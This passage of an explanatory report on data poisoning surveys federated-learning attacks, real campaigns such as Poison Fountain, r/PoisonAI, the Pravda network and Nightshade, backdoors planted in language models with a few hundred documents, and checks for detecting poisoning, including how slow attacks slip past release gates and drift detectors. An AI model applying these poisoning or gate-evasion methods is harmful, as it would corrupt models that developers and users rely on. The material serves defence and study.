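| Small shift by 20% of clients (Baruch and colleagues) | Accuracy falls by 45% | Accuracy falls by 66% with Krum | Not tested |
| Preparation, then one clean batch (Pang and colleagues) | Not tested | Not tested | Helps only if strict |
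| Images made from harmful gradients, 5% of each batch (Bouaziz and colleagues) | Not tested | Multi-Krum fails | Not tested |
| Model poisoning by 0.1% of clients for 5,000 rounds (Shejwalkar and colleagues) | No loss | No loss with Multi-Krum | Accuracy falls by less than 5 points |

For a system with millions of clients, a norm limit is a sensible minimum, because it takes little more computation than plain averaging and didn't reduce accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 data. Multi-Krum compares every pair of updates, or about 12.5 million pairs in a round with 5,000 clients. Krum is a poor choice even without an attacker, because it discards all but one update, and its accuracy in the same clean test fell from 86.6 to 46.9 percent.

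None of these methods reliably prevents backdoors. Baruch and colleagues used shifts of only 0.2 standard deviations to make a CIFAR-10 network misclassify images with a bright square in one corner. With 24 percent of clients compromised, the attack success rate was 81 percent with a trimmed mean and 95 percent with Krum. Plain averaging diluted the attackers' updates and held the rate to 7 percent. Clean accuracy fell by 4 points with the trimmed mean and 7 with Krum. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only availability attacks but note that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor in a federated model despite state-of-the-art defences.

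## Poisoning of deployed systems and public data

Researchers who poison a model in an experiment know which data they altered and can train a clean model for comparison. Outside the laboratory, hardly anyone has both advantages. Campaigners who announce what they put online may not know whether any developer trained on it, and a developer who notices false data may never publish how the data affected the model.

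### False reports to Gmail

Gmail's users help train its spam filter by reporting messages as spam or marking messages in the spam folder as legitimate. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018), who led anti-abuse research at Google, wrote that some of the most advanced spam groups report huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate to skew the filter. Bursztein described at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

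These spammers wanted spam to get through, whereas the dictionary attack on SpamBayes made the filter block legitimate mail. They also labeled the messages themselves, which the SpamBayes attackers couldn't do. In a filter like SpamBayes, a word found in 100 of 5,000 spam messages and 10 of 5,000 legitimate ones has a spam score of about 0.91. If attackers get 101 more messages with that word into the training data as legitimate mail, the score falls to about 0.48, and the filter ignores the word. Gmail handles far more mail, so an attacker would need far more reports.

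Bursztein describes this as the most common kind of poisoning Google saw, and calls it "model skewing" because the attacker tries to shift the boundary between good and bad mail. It is an integrity attack under the 2006 definitions because it lets spam through, but under NIST's scheme it would be an availability attack if it made the filter useless against spam in general.

Google's account is good evidence that attackers try to poison spam filters on a large scale. It gives no figure for how much extra spam reached inboxes, and it can't include attempts that Google missed.

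### The campaigns of 2026

Poison Fountain, which began in January 2026, gives website owners faulty code to put where AI companies' crawlers will collect it. Futurism reported that the code contains logic errors and other bugs, and that the group wants to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" because it considers them a threat to humanity. An anonymous insider told The Register, a technology news site, that the members work for major US AI companies and that poisoning compromises a model's "cognitive integrity", but making models malfunction in general is an availability aim.

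Futurism reported no measured effect, and it was unclear how many websites would take part or whether AI companies could easily filter out the code.

Laboratory results offer only rough guidance on the campaign's chances. Ru and colleagues found that random text did little harm even when it made up a fifth of the training data, but a model can distinguish random text from real text by its context. It can't separate subtly buggy code from working code as easily, because the two look much alike. However, the training data also contains correct code, which works against the bugs. The finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor is therefore a poor guide here, because the trigger in that experiment appeared in no clean document. Models also already learn from plenty of buggy code published by honest programmers.

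A looser campaign formed on the discussion site Reddit in the same month. Members of the forum r/PoisonAI make up absurd stories and see whether AI systems repeat them. Its anonymous moderator told the Brazilian magazine Exame that hatred of generative AI was the only reason for starting it (*Ele criou um fórum no Reddit para sabotar o negócio bilionário da IA no Google*, 2026). Exame counted 34,000 members in August. A few days later, AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) reported 46,000.

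In the forum's best-known success, the search engine DuckDuckGo told users in June that Donald Trump had died of rabies. According to AI Incident Database's *Search engines*, the AI-written answer cited a false local-news article and an unrelated ABC News report. DuckDuckGo fixed the answer and said someone had "deliberately tricked" the feature.

This was probably not training-data poisoning. Many chatbots and search engines look up relevant web pages for each question and give the text to the model, which summarises it without any change to its weights. Teddy Ferdinand, a security specialist quoted by Exame, says that DuckDuckGo's model invented nothing and may have been working correctly. It retrieved false text and summarised it without properly assessing whether the sources were reliable.

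Ferdinand adds that such a system may treat repetition as confirmation. If ten websites copy one Reddit post, the system may count ten sources where a reader may suspect a coordinated campaign. The summary also removes clues that would make a person suspicious, such as an anonymous account or bad writing, and presents the rumour in neutral prose with references.

Published accounts often confuse retrieval with training. The OECD's AI-written entry, *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), blames the false story on hallucination and poisoned training data. Similarly, Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who published an invented ranking of technology reporters by skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots were repeating it within 24 hours. Developers don't normally retrain and release a large model within a day, so the chatbots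 almost certainly found the page through search.

An investigator can often tell the two apart:

- If the false page appeared after the developer had finished collecting training data, the model can't have learned from it.
- If the false answer disappears when the investigator turns off web search or blocks the page, it probably came from retrieval.
- If the answer remains without web search, the model may have learned it in training, but it may also have learned it from another source or made it up.

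Blocking a page can immediately fix an answer retrieved from it, but correcting a false claim stored in the model's weights may require further training.

The forum's effect on Google is harder to judge. Members invented an AI expert called "Dr. Poi Sonai", a pun on "Doctor Poison AI", and published his obituary. Google's AI-generated answer about him described him as a fictional character and an internet meme. Exame treats that answer as a success for the forum, though it repeated the joke without presenting it as fact.

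### The Pravda network

Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites, has used AI tools to publish millions of items. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), a report by DFRLab at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, states that the network almost certainly intends to influence what language models say. If so, it is attempting an integrity attack, since it needs people to trust chatbots that repeat its claims about Ukraine and other subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy.

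Two audits in 2025 reached very different conclusions about the network's influence on chatbots. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims the network had spread. For each claim it used a neutral question, a leading question and a request worded as if from someone trying to spread disinformation. The chatbots repeated the false claims in about a third of the 450 answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), tested four chatbots and found disinformation in only 5 percent of answers.

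The results are closer for how often the chatbots cited the Pravda network. In NewsGuard's audit, 56 of the 450 answers (12 percent) linked to Pravda articles with false claims, while Alyukov and colleagues found references to the network in 8 percent of answers. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how often the chatbots accepted a false claim, which depends on the questions. An audit that includes leading questions and requests for propaganda measures how a chatbot responds to pressure, and shouldn't be used to estimate what an ordinary user sees.

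Alyukov and colleagues explain the references differently. They found that chatbots tended to cite Pravda when reliable sources had written little about the subject, known as a data void. By this account, the network benefits more from gaps in the news than from the volume of its text. Either way, a link shows that a chatbot retrieved a page while answering, so neither audit can show how much the network changed any model's training.

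DFRLab searched Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use to build their datasets, for evidence that models had been trained on Pravda articles. The archive contained 37 articles from Pravda's English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Each monthly release of Common Crawl contains about 2 billion items, so even if all 40,000 had been in a single release, they would have made up 0.002 percent of it. A share that small could still be harmful, since Alber and colleagues measured an effect when medical misinformation made up 0.001 percent of a training dataset. But developers filter the archive before using it, and DFRLab doesn't know how many of the pages any of them kept.

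To find out whether propaganda in the archive reaches a model, DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, the opening sentence of an article and checked whether it could write the rest. They used the base version, which Meta had not yet trained to act as a chatbot, because later training can hide what a model has memorised. Its knowledge ends in December 2023, before Pravda published most of its material, so they had to test other propaganda:

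| Source | What Common Crawl contained | What the model reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| RT, Russian state media | At least 17 copies of a 2023 article with false claims about US–Ukrainian biological laboratories | The article, almost word for word |
| Doppelgänger, a Russian influence operation | Nearly 10,000 pages from one of its websites | Nothing that DFRLab could find |
| Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public-relations firms | Many pages without any article text, plus readable press releases | One press release, almost word for word, and some firms' contact details |

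The number of archived pages did not reliably predict what the model memorised. Repeated copies of one article may have been easier to memorise than thousands of different pages, and Meta's filters may have removed the Doppelgänger site. The model could not have memorised Glassbridge's articles, because their pages load the text with scripts that Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run.

A model that has memorised a piece of propaganda, and can complete it from its first sentence, may still answer a direct question about the laboratories correctly. DFRLab didn't report how its test articles affected answers to ordinary questions. The RT article also doesn't show that anyone tried to poison the model, since RT publishes such articles for human readers.

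DFRLab goes further than these results in its conclusions about Pravda. It writes that Pravda articles in Common Crawl will almost certainly skew future models, which is a reasonable concern but still a prediction. It also writes that only a full retrain can remove such material once a model has learned it. That claim is too strong, because Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor in a language model became less reliable during further training on clean text. Nobody knows whether such training would also weaken a false claim about a war that a model has learned.

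### Nightshade

*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool of the same name that lets artists alter their pictures before posting them online, so that image generators trained on them learn to associate a word with the wrong kind of picture. The noise in unlearnable examples instead gives a classifier a shortcut to the correct label.

Suppose the chosen concept is "dog". The tool starts with a picture x of a dog, a caption that mentions a dog, and a picture a of something else, such as a cat. It then looks for a small change δ to the dog picture that minimises

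‖F(x + δ) − F(a)‖

while keeping the visible difference below a limit. F stands for the features that a generator extracts from a picture. A person still sees a dog with a correct caption, but the generator receives features that resemble a cat's. After training on enough such pairs, it draws something like a cat when a user asks for a dog.

Shan and colleagues report that fewer than 100 altered images can corrupt a concept in Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used image generator. *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2023 that Stable Diffusion drew distorted dogs with too many limbs after training on 50 altered images, and dogs that looked like cats after training on 300.

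A small number of altered images can be enough because most words appear in only a small part of a dataset. In a collection of about 600 million captioned pictures, Shan and colleagues found that more than 92 percent of concepts were each associated with less than 0.04 percent of the images, or 240,000. The altered pictures compete mainly with other pictures of the same concept. They also all shift what the model associates with the word in the same direction, while unaltered pictures of dogs, for example, vary a great deal.

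A Nightshade attack on "dog" also damages a generator's images for related words such as "puppy" and "husky", because the generator represents these words in similar ways. The effects of attacks on different concepts combine, and Shan and colleagues found that a moderate number of attacks could stop a generator from producing meaningful images at all. Many Nightshade attacks together can therefore amount to an availability attack, although a single one is closer to targeted poisoning.

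These results come from laboratory experiments in which the researchers controlled the training. Nightshade's developers reported 250,000 downloads in the five days after its release in January 2024. That shows demand for the tool, but not how many altered pictures ended up in a commercial generator's training data or whether they had any effect there.

Other researchers have since found ways to detect and remove the changes. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) trained a network on pictures altered with publicly available protection tools to estimate what a tool had added. The network detected Nightshade in 99.98 percent of altered images, and subtracting the estimated change removed much of the protection. As with unlearnable images, the artist still succeeds if a company detects the altered pictures and discards them, but not if it cleans them and trains on the result.

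### Why there is so little field evidence

The table summarises what is publicly known about each episode.

| Episode | What people attempted | Effect outside the laboratory | Who reported or measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | Spammers reported spam as legitimate | No published figure | Google, which described the attempts |
| Poison Fountain | Organisers offered faulty code to AI crawlers | None reported | Nobody |
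| r/PoisonAI | Members invented news stories | A false DuckDuckGo answer, probably through retrieval | Journalists and the AI Incident Database |
| Pravda | Websites published pro-Russian text in bulk | False claims in 5% to about 33% of chatbot answers, with no measured effect on training | NewsGuard, and Alyukov and colleagues |
| Nightshade | Artists altered their own pictures | No measured effect on a commercial generator | Its developers measured laboratory effects only |

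The lack of measured effects is weak evidence that the attacks failed. Developers rarely publish the contents of their training data or audits of what they removed, so outsiders have to work from public archives and open models. For example, the most suitable model DFRLab could find for its test was about two generations old and had finished training before most of the material DFRLab wanted to investigate existed.

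Accidental errors can also look like poisoning. In *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith to Tell Its Users to Eat Glue*, 404 Media reported that Google's AI search had advised people to add glue to pizza sauce. The advice came from a joke on Reddit, and there is no sign that its author wanted to mislead an AI system. Someone who saw only the answer couldn't have distinguished it from an attack by r/PoisonAI. Similarly, someone who sees only a model's buggy code can't tell whether it learned the bugs from Poison Fountain or from ordinary programmers.

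Successful attacks may never become public. An integrity attacker who changes a model's answers to a few questions has no reason to announce it, and the model's owner may have no reason to test those questions. Even an availability attack could stay hidden, because a developer whose new model performs badly in testing will probably fix or discard it before release, and outsiders may never hear about the failed training run.

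By contrast, the members of r/PoisonAI wanted people to know about the DuckDuckGo answer, which made it easy for journalists to report. Known cases therefore over-represent pranks that people claim credit for. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that poisoning is "pretty effective" at influencing AI systems and needs little material. But he said its effect on brands and politics would become harder to measure because so much human disinformation already circulates.

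### Protest and collateral harm

Campaigners justify poisoning as a protest against companies that train on other people's work without permission. *In the face of rampant AI, is data poisoning a new form of civil disobedience* (2026), an essay from The Conversation that appeared in Stuff, places it in a tradition that includes the Montgomery bus boycott and workers who sabotaged machinery. The media researcher Thomson compares artists who poison images to people who wear make-up designed to defeat facial recognition. He thinks it may be better to see this poisoning as an innovative response to a violation of moral rights than as a technical nuisance.

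Nightshade's developers make the more limited argument that the tool is meant to make unlicensed training data more expensive to use, so that paying artists becomes an attractive alternative. This could work even if no generator breaks, provided that detecting and cleaning altered pictures costs enough. Tools like LightShed weaken the argument by lowering that cost.

Poison Fountain's organisers want more than payment. An insider told The Register that AI has already spread too widely for regulation to stop it, and that only "weapons" are left.

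Critics doubt that this will help the people it is supposed to protect. The Polish blogger Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, accepts that people can often manipulate AI systems this way, but doubts that doing so is resistance to the exploitation of creative work or the flood of machine-made content. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns that adding false information to the internet worsens a problem critics of AI already complain about. It also suggests that specialised models in hospitals, banks and government may be more vulnerable than the large chatbots, because they often use narrower datasets and undergo fewer security checks.

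Poisoned data carries the greatest risk of collateral harm when anyone might collect it. DFRLab notes that smaller developers and makers of open models are more likely to rely on public archives and less likely to filter them rigorously. A campaign against the largest AI companies could therefore harm their smaller competitors more. False news stories can also mislead people directly, before any model trains on them. A person who searched DuckDuckGo for news of the president received a false answer, and the company corrected it.

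An artist who alters only their own pictures has a stronger case, since a developer can avoid the harm by not using them. But the altered pictures may enter a public dataset that researchers or small companies use in good faith. The damage to a concept such as "dog" then affects everyone who uses a generator trained on that dataset.

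## Which checks in a training pipeline detect which attack

A model's owner can look for poisoning by checking data during collection and filtering, watching the training run, testing the finished model before release and monitoring it in use. Each check compares two things, such as a file and an earlier copy or a new model and the old one, and can detect only attacks that affect that comparison.

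In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and other security agencies from the US, the UK, Australia and New Zealand published joint guidance, *AI Data Security* (2025). It is most useful on the early stages of the pipeline and weaker on how to recognise an attack later. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), encourages federal agencies, defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure to read the guidance.

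### Collection

A cryptographic hash is a short code that software calculates from a file. Changing a single pixel of a picture completely changes its hash, and with modern hash functions nobody has a practical way to make another file with the same hash. If a dataset's curator publishes a hash for each file, a developer who downloads the files later can recalculate the hashes and compare them with the published ones.

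This check catches an attacker who buys an expired web domain that a dataset still links to and replaces the images there. NSA reports that enough domains for an effective attack often cost about $1,000, and as little as $60 for the COYO-700M image collection. It advises developers to discard any file that fails the check. This also discards images that a website has only resized or recompressed, but the loss matters little in a very large collection.

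A matching hash doesn't show that the file was sound when the curator recorded it. If a careless worker labels a fake review as genuine and the site then hashes the record, the record will pass every later check with the wrong label. Most attacks in the earlier sections would also pass, because the data is poisoned before the model's owner receives it. Examples include the spam sent to SpamBayes users, the chaff on the Abilene network and the pictures that artists alter with Nightshade.

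A Wikipedia snapshot that captured false edits will likewise match its hash. Wikipedia publishes its snapshots twice a month at known times, which helps an attacker time the edits. The NSA suggests that Wikipedia copy its pages in random order, or freeze edits long enough for volunteers to review them before release. Both measures force the attacker to keep a false edit in place for longer, but they help little if the edit looks correct to the volunteers.

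Pages that a crawler collects from the open web have no trusted original to compare with, and their owners have good reasons to change them. NSA proposes checking whether such pages agree with each other, for instance by trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. This would stop someone who controls a few sites. It would do less against the Pravda network, which controls many, and it would discard true information that only one site has published. The developer also has to count the copies before removing duplicates.

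Provenance records show where each item came from and who has changed it. The NSA recommends a signed, append-only ledger for these records and advises developers to abort training if the ledger fails its certificate check. Like a hash, a signature doesn't verify that the content is true, and an insider with a valid key can sign poisoned data.

The records are more useful when the owner compares sources. Suppose the review site buys labels from ten firms and normally finds that 5 percent are wrong. A trusted person relabels 100 reviews from each firm. If 20 of one firm's labels are wrong, chance is a very unlikely explanation, because the number of errors in such a sample typically varies by only about two. The site then knows which labels to remove, whether the firm was careless or dishonest. An attacker who spreads false labels evenly over all ten firms would be much harder to find.

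### Filtering

Filters compare each example with the rest of the data or with a trusted sample. They include the outlier filters for linear models, the perplexity filters for text and RONI, which tests how each message affects a spam filter. NSA sensibly recommends cleaning the data in this way before every training run, including fine-tuning. However, Vassilev and colleagues note that cleaning works better when the attacker controls a fairly large part of the data. Filters may also miss the poison described in earlier sections that looks much like the clean data around it.

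A majority vote among several models can determine what is normal without labels. Vassilev and colleagues credit Cretu and colleagues with the first such method, which trained models on different parts of a collection of network traffic. If an attacker poisoned only a short period, the models trained on other periods can outvote the affected ones. The vote is less effective against a boiling-frog attack that poisons every week's traffic.

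An owner can also have people read a random sample. If a fraction f of the data is poisoned and the readers recognise poison when they see it, the chance that a sample of m items contains at least one poisoned item is

1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

If 1 percent of the training data is poisoned, a random sample of 300 items has a 95 percent chance of containing at least one poisoned item. Random sampling is very unlikely to find the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in a language model with 13 billion parameters. If the training data contained 260 million documents, a sample of 10,000 would have about a 1 percent chance of containing any of those 250.

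### Training

During training, the owner can compare contributors' updates or compare models trained on different data. One way to compare updates is robust averaging, which works against extreme updates but not reliably against small, coordinated shifts.

Deep Partition Aggregation, which Vassilev and colleagues list among the defences with a mathematical guarantee, is based on the second comparison. The owner splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each and counts each model's prediction as a vote. Each added example belongs to only one part, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 80 of 100 models classify a review as fake and 20 classify it as genuine. An attacker has to change 30 votes to produce even a tie, so fewer than 30 planted reviews can't change the result.

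The guarantee weakens quickly as the amount of poison grows. The dictionary attack's 101 messages could reach every one of 100 spam filters. Each model also learns from only 1 percent of the data, which may make it less accurate. The NSA recommends combining several distinct models because poison may affect only some of them, but it doesn't specify that they should train on separate data. If they all train on the same poisoned data, there is much less reason to expect most of them to be sound.

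NSA also suggests adding clean data, or slightly altered copies of it, to outnumber the poison. This should help when clean and poisoned examples contain contradictory answers for the same inputs, as with wrong labels. It is poor advice against a backdoor like the one Souly and colleagues planted, because that backdoor's success depended much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the data.

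### A single release test

Before release, the owner usually tests the new model on a holdout set, which is trusted data kept out of training. The holdout set must come from a source the attacker couldn't reach, because a network trained on unlearnable images scores very well on test images that contain the same noise.

Suppose the review site has 10,000 holdout reviews, and its filter gets 95 percent of them right. A different random sample would give a slightly different score. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation:

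√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.95 × 0.05 / 10,000) = 0.0022, or 0.22 percentage points

A fall of 5 points is about 23 times the standard error, which is too large to be chance. Most of the successful availability attacks in earlier sections caused a larger fall. Vassilev and colleagues note, however, that an owner would rather prevent such attacks during training than discover them after paying for the training run.

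If the attack makes the filter misclassify all ten holdout reviews of one rare type, such as reviews of beekeeping equipment, overall accuracy falls by 0.1 points, less than half the standard error.

Testing the old and new models on the same reviews makes the comparison more precise, because only reviews on which their results differ can change the score. If the new model gets b reviews wrong that the old one got right, and corrects c of the old one's mistakes, accuracy falls by (b − c)/n. When the two numbers are similar, the standard error of that change is about

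√(b + c) / n

If ordinary retraining changed the result on 200 reviews, the standard error would be 0.14 points, still too large to detect a fall of 0.1.

Breaking the results down by group makes the attack obvious. If the filter normally gets 5 percent of beekeeping reviews wrong, the chance of four or more errors in ten is only about one in 1,000. Ten reviews are therefore enough to detect a complete failure. Partial failures need larger groups. Let p₀ be the normal accuracy and p₁ the accuracy under attack, and suppose the owner raises an alarm when a group scores more than three standard errors below p₀. To have about an 80 percent chance of detecting the attack, the group needs

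n = ((3√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁))²

items. For a normal accuracy of 95 percent, this gives:

| Accuracy in the group under attack | Fall | Items needed in the group |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20 points | About 26 |
| 85% | 10 points | About 90 |
| 90% | 5 points | About 330 |
| 93% | 2 points | About 1,900 |
| 94% | 1 point | About 7,300 |

A holdout set of 10,000 could therefore cover about 110 groups of 90 items, but it would miss most small losses within them. With 91 items and no attack, a group crosses the limit about 0.6 percent of the time, so an owner who tests 100 such groups after each retraining should expect a false alarm roughly every other round. A second test on new items from the suspicious group would clear most false alarms with little extra testing.

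Choosing the groups is harder. A site can divide reviews by product and seller, a network operator can divide traffic by route, and a hospital can divide questions by disease. None of these divisions isolates an attack on one photograph, or on reviews containing an odd phrase that appears in no holdout review. Vassilev and colleagues call targeted poisoning notoriously hard to defend against and cite an impossibility result for attacks on whole subpopulations.

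Owners who suspect a backdoor can examine the model itself, for example with trigger reconstruction. Another method, Meta Neural Trojan Detection, trains a classifier to tell backdoored models from clean ones. It works on image, speech, text and tabular models, but the owner first has to train thousands of models as training examples for the classifier, which is impractical for a large network.

According to Vassilev and colleagues, Khaddaj and colleagues found that backdoors can't be distinguished from natural features of the data without further assumptions about the attack, which limits what any such inspection can establish. If some training images contain a sticker and are always labeled "speed limit", nothing in training leads the network to treat the sticker differently from the number on the sign. A person can tell that the sticker is irrelevant, but only after seeing what the network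 relies on.

### Small losses over many retrainings

Many owners use a release gate, a rule that blocks a retrained model if its score has fallen too far. Suppose the gate allows a drop of up to 0.5 percentage points from the previous model, and an attacker lowers accuracy by 0.2 points at each retraining. Every model passes the gate, but after 20 rounds accuracy has fallen from 95 to 91 percent.

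Comparing each model with a fixed reference solves this problem. The loss since the reference is 0.2 points in the first round, 0.4 in the second and 0.6 in the third, so the same gate blocks the third model. It is then safer for the owner to go back to the reference and inspect all the data added since than to continue with the second model, which has already lost 0.4 points. The inspection is much easier if the source records show when each item arrived.

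A cumulative-sum test offers another way to catch slow losses. The owner picks an allowance k for harmless losses and a limit h, then updates a running total S after every round:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + loss in round t − k)

The test raises an alarm when the running total S exceeds the limit h. With an allowance of 0.1 and a limit of 1.0, a loss of 0.3 points per round adds 0.2 to S each round. S reaches 1.0 in the fifth round and 1.2 in the sixth, so the alarm sounds after the model has lost 1.8 points.

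The table shows when each rule would react to a steady loss.

| Loss per round | Previous model, gate of 0.5 | Fixed reference, gate of 0.5 | Cumulative sum, allowance 0.1 and limit 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | Never | Round 6 | Never |
| 0.2 points | Never | Round 3 | Round 11 |
| 0.3 points | Never | Round 2 | Round 6 |
| 0.6 points | Round 1 | Round 1 | Round 3 |

These figures, which favor the fixed reference in every way, ignore sampling noise. If the site draws 10,000 new holdout reviews for each test, the difference between two scores has a standard error of 0.22 × √2, or 0.31 points. Even if retraining changes nothing, the new model will score more than 0.5 points worse by chance about 5 percent of the time, so a site that retrains weekly would block a sound model nearly three times a year. Noise also makes detection less certain. In the third round of the attack, when the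 true loss is 0.6 points, the measured loss exceeds 0.5 only about 63 percent of the time.

The cumulative sum is slower but raises far fewer false alarms with these settings. In effect, it compares the current score with the best earlier one, after subtracting the allowance for every round in between. If accuracy doesn't change, noise of this size triggers it less than once in 4,000 rounds. A gate of about 1 point between successive models would raise almost as few false alarms, but a slow attack would never trigger it. With the cumulative sum, an attacker who lowers accuracy by exactly 0.1 points a round can still remove 2 points in 20 rounds without any expected alarm. To limit the total loss, an owner can also compare each model with a fixed reference, using a wider gate.

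More test data would also reduce the noise. With about 34,200 new reviews per round, a fall of 0.5 points would equal three standard errors. Reusing the same 10,000 reviews every round requires less data. If retraining changes the result on 200 of them, a fall of 0.5 points is about 3.5 standard errors. However, developers may gradually tune the model to a test set they use every week, and an attacker who obtains it can look for damage that the test set won't detect.

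A fixed set of reviews also becomes outdated, and so does a fixed model. Suppose the site keeps its first filter as the reference and tests it on current reviews, where changing language lowers its score by 0.3 points a round. Clean retraining would keep a new filter at 95 percent, but poisoning lowers that by 0.2 points a round. After ten rounds, the old filter scores 92 percent and the poisoned one 93. The gate registers a 1-point improvement, although poisoning has lowered the new filter's score by 2 points. Comparing with the original score of 95 percent would reveal the loss, but would also block unpoisoned models if fake reviews had become harder to recognise.

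### Monitoring a model in use

After release, correct labels arrive late or never, so the owner often has to monitor the model's inputs and outputs. Suppose the site receives 5,000 reviews a day and its filter normally blocks 20 percent of them. Chance would typically move that share by about 0.6 percentage points from day to day. A jump to 30 percent clearly means something has changed, though the cause could be a surge in fake reviews rather than poisoning. A backdoor that lets a few reviews through would not visibly change the share.

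Staff may still discover an integrity attack when the attacker uses it. If an honest seller complains about a competitor's obviously fake reviews, staff can look for an unusual phrase that those reviews share and then search the training data for it. Vassilev and colleagues describe a technique called poison forensics, which traces a detected attack back to the training examples responsible. This technique limits further damage but depends on someone noticing the first failure.

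Automatic drift detectors monitor for changes that make a model outdated. Most track the model's errors or the statistical properties of the data (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020, *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*). The Drift Detection Method checks for a rise in the error rate. A variant measures the distance between successive errors, which makes it better at finding slow changes but worse at finding sudden ones. The Page–Hinkley test accumulates differences between current and earlier accuracy, much like the cumulative sum above.

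An attacker can exploit the response to these alarms. Many detectors first issue a warning, and the system starts storing recent examples and training a replacement model on them. If the change continues, a second signal makes the system switch to the new model. An attacker who injects enough false data to trigger both signals may therefore cause the system to replace a sound model with one trained largely on poisoned data. The owner should test the replacement on trusted data before switching, even if that means using an outdated model a little longer.

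Malware classifiers can have a related weakness. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the owner retrains on the most unusual programs, so an unusual poisoned program is more likely to enter the training set. Analysts receive too many files from public sharing platforms to notice every small alteration.

### Telling drift from poisoning

According to NSA, gradual changes are more likely to be drift, while abrupt and dramatic ones are more likely to be an attack. This rule suits a sudden, large availability attack, but it would mislead the owner of a system under gradual attack, such as the Abilene detector in the boiling-frog attack or the review site that loses 0.2 points at every retraining.

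Drift can also be abrupt. Korycki and Krawczyk give the example of a sensor that suddenly breaks, so that the whole system has to adapt. Even the guidance lists sudden causes of drift, such as a data supplier switching from miles to kilometres. An operator who followed the rule strictly would search for an intruder in that case and ignore an attacker who works gradually.

Korycki and Krawczyk wrote in 2020 that existing drift detectors couldn't distinguish real drift from drift simulated by an attacker. They designed a detector that learns to reconstruct normal data and limits the influence of corrupted examples, and they report that it was highly robust in their experiments. But if an attacker imitates a plausible change closely enough, a detector can't distinguish it from real drift without information from outside the data stream.

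Newly collected data from a trusted source provide such information. The owner tests both the model from before the suspected change and the retrained one on them:

| Older model on new trusted data | Retrained model on new trusted data | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than before | As good as before | Drift, which retraining has corrected |
| As good as before | Worse than before | A fault in the new training data or in the training run |
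| Worse than before | Worse than before | Drift that retraining hasn't corrected, possibly with poison as well |

For the review filter, the second row would mean that real reviews have not changed in a way that hurts the old model's performance, so the problem is in what the new model learned. The owner can then retrain several times, leaving out a different source each time, to find which data cause the drop in performance. Results for each group matter here too, because both drift and poisoning can affect only part of the data.

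The comparison separates faulty training data from a changing world, but it can't establish intent. A supplier who changes units produces the same numbers whether the change is a mistake or deliberate. Investigators would need other evidence, such as accounts created on the same day or false labels that all favour one seller. The owner has to remove the bad data either way, but intent matters afterwards, because a careless supplier may accept a correction while an attacker will probably try again.

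### What EU law will require

The joint guidance is advice, but the EU's AI Act will make some protection against poisoning compulsory for high-risk AI systems. Under Article 15(5), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, these systems' technical safeguards must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that manipulate training data. The same requirement covers tampering with pretrained components, which the Act calls model poisoning.

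This duty does not apply yet. Under the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI inside regulated products. The first date was originally 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it through an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the uses in the first group, and medical devices and machinery among the products in the second. An ordinary email spam filter would not normally belong to either group.

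Article 15(5) doesn't prescribe a particular test, and a company could argue that an expensive one isn't appropriate for its system. Other parts of the article may help. The provider has to declare the system's accuracy in its instructions for use, and the system has to perform consistently throughout its life. An owner could use the declared figure as the fixed reference for a release gate. Systems that keep learning after release must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The owner would need to control much of the same data to comply with that provision, although it isn't specifically about attackers.

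### The cases compared

The table lists the main cases from the earlier sections. The last column gives the check that worked best in published tests, or shows that nobody has reported one.

| Case | Goal | Means | Speed | Measure that reveals it | Check that works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpamBayes, dictionary attack | Availability | Spam full of ordinary words | One retraining | Share of legitimate mail that the filter misclassifies | RONI |
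| SpamBayes, focused attack | Integrity | Spam with the words of one expected message | One retraining | Result for that message | None reliable; RONI rejected at most a quarter of the attack messages |
| Abilene network detector | Integrity | Extra traffic along one route | One week, or many weeks in a boiling-frog attack | Missed floods on that route | A robust detector, PCA-GRID |
| Linear regression | Availability | Crafted points with extreme target values | One training run | Error on trusted data | TRIM, against attackers who don't plan for it |
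| Unlearnable images | Availability | Faint noise on almost every image | One training run | Accuracy on independent clean images | Training a simple model on the suspect images |
| BadNets | Integrity | A small patch and wrong labels | One training run | Attack success rate with the patch | Activation clustering or trigger reconstruction, unless the attacker adapts |
| *Witches' Brew* | Integrity | Faint noise on 1% of images | One training run | Result for the target photograph | None reliable |
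| Language model, gibberish backdoor | Integrity | 250 documents with a trigger | One pretraining run | Perplexity after the trigger | A perplexity filter might work, but nobody has measured it for this attack |
| Language model, false medical claims | Integrity | Misinformation in the training text | One training run | Harmful answers to medical questions | Checking answers against a knowledge graph |
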